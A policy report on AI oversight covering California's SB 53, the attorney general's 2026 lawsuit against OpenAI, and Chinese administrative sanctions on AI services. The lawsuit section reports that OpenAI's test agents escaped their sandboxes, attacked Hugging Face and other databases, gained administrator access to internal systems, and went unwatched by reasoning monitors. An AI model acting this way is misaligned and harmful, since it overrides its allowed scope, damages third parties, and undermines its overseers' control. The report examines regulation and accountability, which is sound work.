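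Cal OES has hired at least one person who knows the subject well. While at the University of Oxford, Michael Chen helped write the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on carrying out SB 53. His job at Cal OES is not public, so it is unclear whether he holds one of the two SB 53 posts. Another co-author, the former California Supreme Court justice Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, went to Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers went to OpenAI. The state and developers are recruiting from the same small group of people.

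### The attorney general's AI program

Attorney General Rob Bonta said in early 2026 that his office was "beefing up" its own expertise with an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. The program's work goes well beyond frontier safety. Bonta talked about chatbots that have sexually explicit conversations with young people or tell them how to kill themselves, and his office was investigating xAI over sexualised images of real people.

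A bill, SB 69, would have required the attorney general to have such a program, with a dedicated team and an annual public report, and to hire or train technical staff as well as lawyers. According to CalMatters, a committee held back the bill in August 2025. Bonta could still build the program without the bill, but he does not have to report on its work each year. He is not known to have said how many staff it has, and it is unclear whether any of them could evaluate a model themselves.

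The office can hire outside experts for a particular case, as it planned to do for gambling. It can pay them from sources including the state's Unfair Competition Law Fund, which receives penalties from consumer protection cases and pays for new ones. The state has lent $280 million from the fund to its general budget since 2024. According to the Senate committee's agenda, the balance was projected to fall from $216 million at the end of 2024–25 to $1.9 million in 2026–27, with repayment not due until around 2027–28. Bonta sued OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law in November 2026, when the fund was expected to be almost empty. Legislators could provide other money for the case, but he may have to ask for it.

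### The first year of reports

There is no known public count of the incident reports or internal-risk summaries that Cal OES has received. Cal OES's best-known decision concerned the attack on Hugging Face, an incident that OpenAI did not have to report. Arnold and Llerena (2026) argued soon afterwards, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, that the attack showed a need for better rules on sharing information.

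From January 2027, Cal OES must send the governor and the Legislature an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed. It must combine the information, remove the developers' names and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These limits will make it hard to write a useful report, because so few companies train frontier models that even a brief description of an incident could identify the developer.

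If Cal OES reported very few incidents, or none, it would be hard to tell whether developers had avoided serious accidents or their accidents had fallen outside SB 53's narrow definition. To make the report informative, Cal OES would have to explain what kinds of incident developers had asked about or the public had reported, including those that did not qualify.

On 18 September, Newsom asked for a wider definition. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) directed the Government Operations Agency, which oversees much of the state's administration, to consult Cal OES and national experts on changes to the law. The agency's November recommendations would cover more kinds of incident and cut the deadline for reporting critical ones from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

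Cal OES would then receive more reports, and many would arrive before the developer understood what had happened. OpenAI took more than 48 hours, counting from when it first contacted Hugging Face, to connect the intrusion in its own network with the attack on that company. Early reports are useful in an emergency, but Cal OES would need staff who can interpret incomplete technical information, and two posts would be very few for that work.

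### The yearly review of definitions and CalCompute

The Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. These definitions set the law's scope using thresholds for computation and revenue. A computation threshold can go out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation.

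The department can only make recommendations, and the Legislature has to pass a new law to change a definition. The July 2025 version of the bill would have let the attorney general update the definition of a "large developer" through regulations, according to the California Assembly's analysis. That would have been quicker, but it would have let the official who sues developers decide which of them the law covers.

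SB 53 also provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing. The Government Operations Agency must send the Legislature a plan for it by 1 January 2027, but according to the California Legislature's analysis, the law made even the planning depend on funding from the Legislature. In November 2026 the state was still discussing how to pay for the cluster. The new recommendations propose a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors. During his campaign, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra supported funding CalCompute.

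If the state builds CalCompute, university researchers could use it to develop tests and study models whose weights are public. It would help much less with an investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic, because they keep the weights of their leading models private and SB 53 does not require them to share those weights with the state.

### An emergency agency as AI regulator

In July 2025 the bill still had developers reporting to the attorney general, but by September legislators had amended it to send the reports to Cal OES, the emergency agency. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee was told that the official estimate of the bill's costs left out Cal OES because of the late amendments. The Legislature therefore chose the agency without an estimate of what the new work would cost.

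The forum post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* said that the law "suddenly makes Cal OES an important governing body for frontier AI". One objection is that the agency's expertise is in disasters. When acting director Tina Curry gave senators an overview of the agency in March 2026, she talked about wildfires, delayed federal aid, the emergency phone network and the coming Olympics, but did not mention AI (*Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5*, transcript by CalMatters, 2026). The committee had listed SB 53 among the items it did not plan to discuss.

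Cal OES's work on a new 911 system also gives some cause for concern. The agency expected to finish by 2022 and now expects to finish in 2030. The delay alone proves little, because managing telephone contractors is very different from reviewing AI incidents. But the Senate committee's staff also found that Cal OES's earlier updates had left out or understated serious problems. This finding is more relevant because SB 53 relies on Cal OES to tell legislators what is going wrong at AI companies.

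There is still a good case for having Cal OES receive the reports. It houses a cybersecurity centre and the State Threat Assessment Center, which both already handle confidential information about threats. Curry said both were in "real time connection" with federal partners and the intelligence community. If a model helped someone attack a power grid or make a pathogen, Cal OES would have to coordinate the state's response no matter who received the first report. Developers may also speak more openly to an agency that cannot sue them, though they know it can forward their reports to one that can.

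These advantages apply mainly to urgent incidents. A quarterly summary of the risks from a developer's internal models is a technical document about events that may never happen, and experience with floods and cyberattacks helps only a little in judging it. Cal OES is a sensible place to send emergency reports, but it needs its own AI specialists or regular outside help to use the risk summaries properly.

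### The Carnegie report and outside verifiers

The Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), is a guide to putting SB 53 into practice. Its title comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the experts whose work led to the law. The phrase means that the state should trust developers to choose their own safety practices but check what they say about those practices.

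The authors advise California to decide early how it will sort incident reports and how detailed safety frameworks should be, because these choices will shape how it handles AI risk for years. Cal OES would need to decide which reports need immediate action, which to forward and which only to count. More detailed frameworks would be easier for the attorney general to enforce. The authors also warn that acting too early can entrench bad policies, which is a reason not to fix every test in advance. A reasonable compromise would be for developers to state exactly which tests they will run and what results would delay a release, but be free to change the tests as methods improve.

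Singer and colleagues write that this approach gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, disagreed about SB 53 in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It objected that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance", which leaves the state dependent on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI is right about the law as it stands. The Carnegie authors accept part of this criticism, and want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

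California plans to get much of this expertise from outside government. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, on independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405, on a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to use these organisations or auditors, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The November recommendations would require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

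Outside testers also have trouble staying independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the work continues. The November recommendations suggest that the state could assign auditors to developers itself and should be able to revoke the licences of auditors who lack independence or skill.

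That would remove some of the pressure, but it would also give state officials the harder job of recognising a poor evaluation, choosing the right auditor for a given risk and deciding whether a finding justified a shutdown. California can hire others to run the tests, but it needs its own staff to make those decisions. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria that verification organisations must meet.

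## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents in which the company had lost control of its agents. He sued under the Unfair Competition Law and California's public nuisance law, which are both much older than SB 53 and apply to businesses of every kind. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company it controls.

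### The investigation and the subpoena

The investigation became public at the start of September. Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

On 30 September, Attorney General Bonta's office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to the complaint as summarised in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). This is a formal demand for information that the attorney general can make before suing. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* reports that Bonta revealed the subpoena on Thursday, 1 October. A day earlier, news had emerged that the Federal Trade Commission was probably stepping up its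 own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI 47 days after serving the subpoena. He alleges that the company "thwarted" the investigation and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders about selected incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. Seven weeks is a short time for a large company to search its records, and lawyers often hand over documents in stages, which could explain an incomplete response. OpenAI would still need a good reason to redact messages for a state investigator when it had already sent them to people outside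 the company.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In July, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* had pointed out that nobody in government knew how often such incidents happened at companies that didn't disclose them. The state now has a count for one company, but not a measure of how serious the incidents were, since "loss of control" could cover both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into a hospital.

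The complaint does describe some of the other incidents. It alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases of sensitive health information. It also alleges that the agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

The dispute over the subpoena shows a weakness in Attorney General Bonta's position. He has to ask a court to enforce a subpoena, while the European Commission can fine a developer that gives an incomplete answer. In a lawsuit, the state can demand internal documents and question engineers under oath, and the judge can penalise OpenAI for refusing. These stronger powers may be one reason he sued so soon.

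### The 2025 restructuring agreement

Bonta already had unusual power over OpenAI because California's attorney general supervises charities and OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2025, OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with investors and a stated public mission. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) describes a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations". Bonta agreed not to oppose the plan, and OpenAI accepted conditions in a memorandum of understanding dated 27 October 2025.

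The memorandum, published by the California Attorney General's Office (2025), contains several commitments on safety:

- On safety and security, the for-profit company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and can stop a release.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general before it makes material changes to the committee's authority.
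- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, or more often if needed, and OpenAI must give the office timely information about its operations.

OpenAI cannot withdraw from the memorandum without the attorney general's consent, and disputes about it go to the same court that is hearing the lawsuit. Bonta made his decision conditional on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him, and reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had misled him about safety, he could argue that he was free to challenge the restructuring. A court would be very reluctant to undo the restructuring a year later, but even a small chance that it would do so would worry investors more than most fines.

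The lawsuit and the memorandum could reinforce each other. The complaint blames the attack on a culture that put growth ahead of safety. If the state proves that the for-profit company's directors put growth first when making safety decisions, it will also have good evidence that they broke the commitment to consider only the mission. But the complaint's title page does not cite charity law, so the memorandum seems to be a separate source of pressure rather than the basis for a main claim.

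Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors the restructuring, doubts that the safety committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. But its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's case against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. The coalition could not establish whether the committee had known about the earlier escapes from OpenAI's test environments.

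The memorandum gives the state little technical help. It does not grant access to models, and the quarterly meetings are no substitute for incident reports. OpenAI must reimburse the attorney general for outside experts, but only when they review certain major corporate changes, such as a change of control.

### The Unfair Competition Law

Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to prove that a business practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, but not that anyone lost money.

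A practice is unlawful if it breaks almost any other law. The public nuisance claim could establish such a violation, as could a breach of the laws against hacking. But the hacking laws generally require someone to have acted knowingly, and OpenAI can reply that no employee intended the attack. Bonta seems ready for that argument. He said at his press conference, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026: *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

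The meaning of "unfair" is less settled. One common test weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. OpenAI can reasonably argue that its testing was useful, because it needs to find out how well its models can hack before it sells them. The state would answer that OpenAI could have run the same tests with better isolation and monitoring.

The state's best claim is probably that OpenAI engaged in fraudulent practices. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not mean to. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its main published safety policy, Headwaters Wire reports. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors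 that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The company might argue that its policy set out goals rather than facts, or that customers did not choose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI tests unreleased models.

The law sets a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and Bonta is seeking it from each of the two defendants. SB 53's maximum for a single violation is 400 times higher. But the total under the Unfair Competition Law can still be very large, because courts have wide discretion over what to count:

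| What the court might count | Number | Maximum for both defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Recorded actions in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Californians who received a misleading statement (hypothetical) | 1 million | $5 billion |

Courts have sometimes counted misleading communications one by one. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a similar one on false advertising. The trial judge had imposed $1,250 per violation, mostly counting marketing materials. Bonta would need comparable evidence that OpenAI's claims about testing reached many people. A safety policy that few customers have read would support a much lower total than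 an advertising campaign.

The judge must also consider how serious, persistent and wilful the conduct was, and what the defendant can afford. SB 53's penalty clause mentions only severity, so the older law gives a court a clearer reason to set a higher penalty for a richer company.

Bonta is also asking for disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up money it gained by breaking the law. That amount would be hard to calculate because OpenAI never sold the prototype behind most of the attack. The state would have to show that lax testing saved the company money or brought in revenue some other way. Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, reports that the state wants monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists civil penalties and court orders, and the Unfair Competition Law does not provide for damages.

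### Public nuisance and abatement

In California, a nuisance is something that harms health or obstructs the use of property in a way that interferes with people's enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that the defendant's conduct helped cause it.

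Typical cases concern pollution or dangerous buildings, but California has also used the law against manufacturers. In 2019, three companies agreed to pay $305 million after courts found that they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

Applying this law to AI testing is harder. The attack on Hugging Face had one main victim and did little damage to its customers, so Bonta relies heavily on the risk to everyone else. He argues in the complaint that any internet-connected product or service could be at risk, citing power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions, Barmann reports. A judge may ask whether a danger that has not yet harmed most of these people already interferes with their rights.

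The state's evidence on foresight is stronger. Not For Private Gain, drawing on OpenAI's account, reports that the company's staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests on 27 June but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July. The recorded attack began two days later. These dates make it hard for OpenAI to say it had no warning, although its staff may not have understood how serious the signs were.

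If the state wins, the judge can order abatement, which means removing the cause of the nuisance. In the lead paint case, abatement took the form of a fund to make homes safe. OpenAI might have to rebuild test environments or pay some of the costs of protecting other organisations. The state argues in its complaint that the public should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from unsafe experiments, which suggests that it may ask for such payments.

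### Why Bonta chose the older laws

The complaint's title page does not cite SB 53, and the reports on the complaint by Headwaters Wire, Barmann and Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, do not mention a claim based on it. SB 53 is therefore probably not central to the case, although the complaint could still allege a breach of it as an unlawful practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta is not known to have explained why the title page omits SB 53, so his reasons can only be inferred.

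The most obvious reason is that SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack. Cal OES had already said publicly that the incident did not qualify, and Bonta would have had to persuade a judge otherwise.

Another likely reason is that OpenAI published a separate, narrower policy in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework mostly covers released models, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models used internally. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking the framework it adopted under that law, so OpenAI could break a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework without owing an SB 53 penalty. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the same promise can be evidence that the company misled the public.

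This limits what a developer can gain by writing a weak policy for regulators and a more impressive one for everyone else. It may also encourage companies to withdraw their more ambitious promises. The public would then lose a useful standard for judging them, but the published policies would be closer to what the companies do.

The older laws also let a court order OpenAI to change its behaviour, which SB 53's penalty clause does not.

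### Why an injunction could matter more than the money

Even the $88 million in the table would be 0.44% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion. An injunction could affect how OpenAI develops every future model. A judge could order the company to cut hacking tests off from the internet, run monitors on every test, or report escapes to the state within days. The judge could also appoint an outside expert, at OpenAI's expense, to check that it complied.

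An injunction could cover models that OpenAI has not released, which the EU's AI Act largely excludes and no California agency can currently inspect. OpenAI also could not decide for itself when to stop complying, as it can with a voluntary promise. According to the complaint, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, the day after Bonta served the subpoena. The penalty for violating an injunction is up to $6,000 for each intentional violation, with each day of a continuing breach counted separately, and a judge can also hold a company in contempt.

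The state can ask for a preliminary injunction before trial. If it shows that it will probably win, California courts generally presume that a delay would harm the public more than an order would harm the defendant. A judge might still hesitate to interfere with research on such a scale, especially if OpenAI argued that badly designed restrictions would prevent it from finding dangerous abilities.

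Writing the order would require more technical expertise from the attorney general's office than proving the case would. If the order required only "adequate" monitoring, the two sides would soon argue about what that word meant. A detailed list of software controls could be obsolete within a year. The best order would probably state the results OpenAI must achieve, such as preventing test agents from reaching outside systems, and give an independent expert enough access to check whether OpenAI had achieved them. Bonta's office would then need people who could understand the expert's reports.

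### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified, Barmann reports. Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed break-ins by their own models, and Bonta has not sued them over those incidents. But the state can start with the case that has the strongest evidence. Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact, and the complaint alleges that OpenAI continued despite repeated warnings. The comparison with other labs may help OpenAI more when the judge decides whether its testing fell below reasonable industry practice.

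OpenAI also said it had improved safety since the summer, according to Wells. This may be its most useful argument against an injunction or an abatement order, since both are meant to prevent future harm. The state would have to show that the danger remains, which requires recent information from inside the company, so the dispute over the subpoena affects the outcome of the case as well as the investigation.

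Most of the published criticism of the suit has come from OpenAI. A more general objection is that the suit could discourage candour, because much of the complaint relies on OpenAI's own disclosures and other developers may conclude that it is safer to say less. A court could reduce this risk by giving a company credit for disclosing incidents early. Bonta could do the same in a settlement, but he would have little reason to reward OpenAI if it did withhold most of what he asked for.

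Other states have also used general laws against OpenAI. Florida sued in June over the safety of ChatGPT under consumer protection, public nuisance and other laws, and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). Many of the eight states' claims resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta. Rulings in these cases could show how willing judges are to apply old laws to AI companies, but would not bind a California court.

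Bonta defended the lawsuit again in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*. By early December there was no reported ruling, settlement or formal answer from OpenAI. That is normal, because a defendant in California usually has 30 days to respond after it receives a complaint. The judge had therefore not yet tested the state's allegations.

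## Administrative sanctions in China

Unlike California's attorney general, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can punish a company without going to court. It punished several generative AI services this way in 2025 and 2026. Most of the sanctions it published were mild, and none concerned a catastrophic risk from a model.

### The penalty clause of the 2023 measures

China's main rules on generative AI are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in 2023. Their penalty clause, Article 21, sets no fine amounts. It refers regulators to other laws, mainly the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. If no other law covers a breach, the regulator can warn the company, criticise it publicly and order it to fix the problem by a deadline. If the company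 refuses, or the case is serious, the regulator can suspend the service.

The clause takes this form partly because Chinese ministries cannot create large fines in their own rules. The Administrative Penalty Law mostly reserves that power for the legislature and the State Council, China's cabinet.

A developer that had a dangerous model but broke none of the other laws could therefore face a warning or a suspension, but not a fine. The measures also do not apply to a model that a company develops or uses without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not have covered a prototype like the one behind most of the attack on Hugging Face.

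### Fines under the Cybersecurity Law

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025). Two amended articles matter most to AI companies, and both apply to "network operators", which can be almost any company that runs an online service. Article 61 covers operators that fail to secure their networks or prepare for security incidents. Article 69 covers those that fail to stop or remove prohibited information, keep records of it and report it.

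The amounts below, in RMB, come from the English translation in Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law*.

| Seriousness | Security failure: company | Security failure: responsible individuals | Content failure: company | Content failure: responsible individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10,000–50,000 | None | 50,000–500,000 | None |
| Company refuses to correct it, or the breach is more serious | 50,000–500,000 | 10,000–100,000 | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 |
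| Severe consequences | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 | No separate level | No separate level |
| Particularly severe consequences | 2–10 million | 200,000–1 million | 2–10 million | 200,000–1 million |

Operators of critical infrastructure pay higher fines for security failures than other operators at the two lower levels. The law gives a large data leak as an example of severe consequences, and the loss of a critical system's main functions as an example of particularly severe ones. It gives no examples for content failures, so the CAC has more freedom to decide when one deserves the highest fine.

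Regulators have stronger powers over a company that leaves banned content online than over one that protects its network badly, unless the security failure does real damage. In an ordinary case, the maximum fine for a content failure is ten times the maximum for a security failure. For content failures, Article 69 also lets regulators suspend a business, close its website or app and revoke its licences, while Article 61 provides only for warnings, correction orders and fines for security failures.

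The amendment also added an article on AI, which commits the state to monitoring AI risks and improving safety supervision. But the article imposes no duties on companies and sets no penalties.

The top fine of RMB 10 million is about $1.4 million, slightly more than SB 53's maximum for one violation. For a company with annual revenue of RMB 20 billion, it is 0.05% of that revenue.

If a foreign organisation endangers China's cybersecurity and the consequences are serious, the Ministry of Public Security and other departments can freeze its assets.

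### Fines for misusing data

The Data Security Law of 2021 sets similar fines. A company that neglects basic data protection faces a fine of RMB 50,000 to RMB 500,000, rising to up to RMB 2 million if it refuses to correct the problem or causes a serious leak. The maximum fine, RMB 10 million, applies to the worst breaches of the rules on "core data", the state's most sensitive category, and to serious cases of illegally sending "important data" abroad. Important data is information that could harm national security or the public interest if it leaked. In the export cases, responsible managers can also be fined up to RMB 1 million each.

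Only the Personal Information Protection Law ties fines to a company's size. The maximum fine in a serious case is RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The law does not specify whether this means turnover in China or worldwide. For the company with RMB 20 billion in revenue, 5% is RMB 1 billion, a hundred times the maximum under the Cybersecurity Law. Regulators can also fine responsible managers up to RMB 1 million and temporarily bar them from senior posts.

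The largest known penalty of this kind predates the generative AI measures. In July 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi RMB 8.026 billion, then about $1.2 billion, mainly for illegally collecting personal information. That was about 4.6% of Didi's 2021 revenue, close to the legal maximum. The CAC also fined Didi's chief executive and its president RMB 1 million each. By then Didi's main app had been off Chinese app stores for a year, and it did not return until January 2023.

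No generative AI company is known to have received a fine that large. A developer could face one for mishandling users' personal information. But if a model caused a disaster without any misuse of personal information, the turnover-based fine would not apply, and the CAC could probably fine the developer at most RMB 10 million for a single breach.

### Sanctions other than fines

The CAC often starts by summoning a company's managers to a regulatory interview (*yuetan*), where officials describe the problem and tell them to fix it. An interview is not formally a penalty, so the CAC does not have to prove a breach first, and the company would struggle to challenge it in court. Managers still have reason to comply, because the same officials can later impose a penalty and decide whether the company's next product may launch.

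An order to correct usually sets a deadline. A company that ignores the order faces a higher level of fine under the Cybersecurity Law. A formal warning goes on the company's record, and public criticism makes the breach known to customers and investors.

The CAC can also have an app removed from app stores. People who have already installed the app can usually keep using it, but the company gets no new users. Suspension or closure stops the service for everyone. The 2025 amendment added apps to the provisions on closing websites, making it clear that regulators can shut down a service that exists only as an app.

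At the extreme, regulators can revoke the permit a company needs for a particular business, or the general licence it needs to operate at all. There is no known case of this happening to a leading AI developer. The government wants these companies to compete with American ones, so a threat to close one permanently would be hard to believe. A suspension of a few weeks is much more plausible.

### Filing as leverage

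Before launching a service that has "public opinion attributes" or could mobilise people socially, a company must carry out a security assessment and file the service with the CAC. This wording is vague enough to cover almost any chatbot open to the public. Similar duties already applied to recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* by the Han Kun lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026).

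By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services, including 133 in September and October, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that use an already filed model through an API. A service must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number.

In practice, the CAC can withhold a service's filing number until it is satisfied with the service, even though the word "filing" suggests that the company merely informs the regulator. The 2023 measures set no deadline for the CAC's decision. If a company expected a new chatbot to earn RMB 100 million a month, a three-month delay would cost it RMB 300 million in revenue, 30 times the maximum fine under the Cybersecurity Law. The CAC would not have to prove a breach, and the company would have no penalty decision to appeal.

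App stores help enforce the requirement. Huawei now checks for filing and labelling when it reviews generative AI apps, according to the CAC's July 2026 account of its campaign against AI misuse.

This leverage is strongest before launch, because suspending a service that millions of people already use would disrupt them as well as punish the company. Filing also gives the CAC no leverage over a model that a company keeps for its own use.

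A filing number is also uncertain evidence of safety. The Ministry of Public Security's cybersecurity bureau inspected filed models and services during 2026. It called filing an entry procedure and not proof of safety, according to National Business Daily's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026). The bureau added that a company that builds a public service on someone else's filed model still needs its own registration and security assessment.

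### Leniency and appeals

The amended Cybersecurity Law refers to the leniency rules in the Administrative Penalty Law. Under those rules, an agency must reduce the penalty if a company undoes the harm on its own initiative, admits a breach that the agency did not know about, or gives important help to an investigation. A company faces no penalty for a minor breach that does no harm if it corrects the breach promptly. The agency can also waive the penalty for a first offender if the harm was slight.

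A company can normally avoid a penalty if it proves that it was not at fault, whereas in the EU the Commission bears the burden of proof. A developer that did not know what its agents were doing would therefore need convincing evidence that it had monitored them properly.

Before imposing a penalty, the agency must tell the company the facts and legal grounds and consider its reply. The company can demand a hearing if it faces a large fine, a suspension of its business or the loss of a licence, but it must do so within five days.

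A penalized company normally has 60 days to apply for administrative reconsideration, in which a government body reviews the decision. It can also sue within six months. If the CAC made the decision, the application goes back to the CAC, so a lawsuit is more independent. A court can cancel an unlawful penalty or reduce one that is clearly inappropriate, but the penalty normally stays in force in the meantime, so a company whose service is offline might gain little from winning a year later.

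The published AI cases contain no record of any company appealing. Most of the sanctions were too small to justify a dispute with a regulator whose approval the company would need again.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

China began requiring visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content in September 2025. The CAC announced its first known group of sanctions under these rules on 25 November, when it issued warnings and correction orders and had apps removed from stores, according to Digital Policy Alert.

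ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is the best-known company to face a sanction. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced action against its video editor Jianying, its chatbot app Maoxiang and its image and video generator Jimeng. TechNode's *China penalizes AI platforms over failure to label AI-generated content* (2026) reported that they had broken the Cybersecurity Law, the generative AI measures and the labelling rules. It calls two of the products CapCut and Dreamina. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) reported that regulators questioned the companies, ordered them to correct the problem, issued warnings and penalised the individuals responsible. Reuters noted that the CAC gave no details of the penalties.

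Two smaller cases were among ten that the CAC published on 15 September 2026, which the state news agency Xinhua reproduced in *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (2026). A company in Sichuan ran a mini-program, a small app inside WeChat, that generated text and images without the required labels. The company had also not met the security assessment requirements. Regulators ordered the program offline. A company in Jiangsu resold access to several other companies' models through two websites without a security assessment. The regulator warned the company, ordered it to make corrections, and took action against the staff responsible.

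In *Key Takeaways from the CAC's Latest Enforcement Cases*, HexCode (2026) highlights the second case because many businesses offer services built on other companies' models. HexCode adds that the case does not mean every such product needs a security assessment.

Like the CAC, the State Administration for Market Regulation, which polices competition and advertising, punishes AI companies. In February 2026 it published a case against Shanghai Entropy Cloud Network Technology for deceptive marketing of AI services. The fine was RMB 62,692.70 (about $9,000), according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued CNY 62'692.7 fine*.

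| Announced | Service or company | Breach | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Several mobile apps | Labelling | Warnings, correction orders, removal from app stores |
| February 2026 | Shanghai Entropy Cloud | Deceptive marketing | Fine of RMB 62,692.70 |
| April 2026 | ByteDance's Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng | Labelling | Interviews, correction orders, warnings, penalties for individuals |
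| September 2026 | Unnamed company in Sichuan | Labelling and security assessment | Service taken offline |
| September 2026 | Unnamed company in Jiangsu | No security assessment | Correction order, warning, action against staff |

The police also enforce the laws on cybersecurity and data. Between January and mid-September 2026, they handled 38,000 administrative cases against organisations that had neglected their duties under these laws, according to the Beijing News' *公安部公布网络安全行政执法10起典型案例* (2026). The published examples involve ordinary failures such as insecure routers and leaking databases. The cases show how many officers can do this kind of work, but not how many understand AI models.

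AI service providers in China also risk criminal prosecution. The first conviction of a provider, over pornographic content, had reached an appeal hearing by January 2026, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

### The campaign against AI misuse

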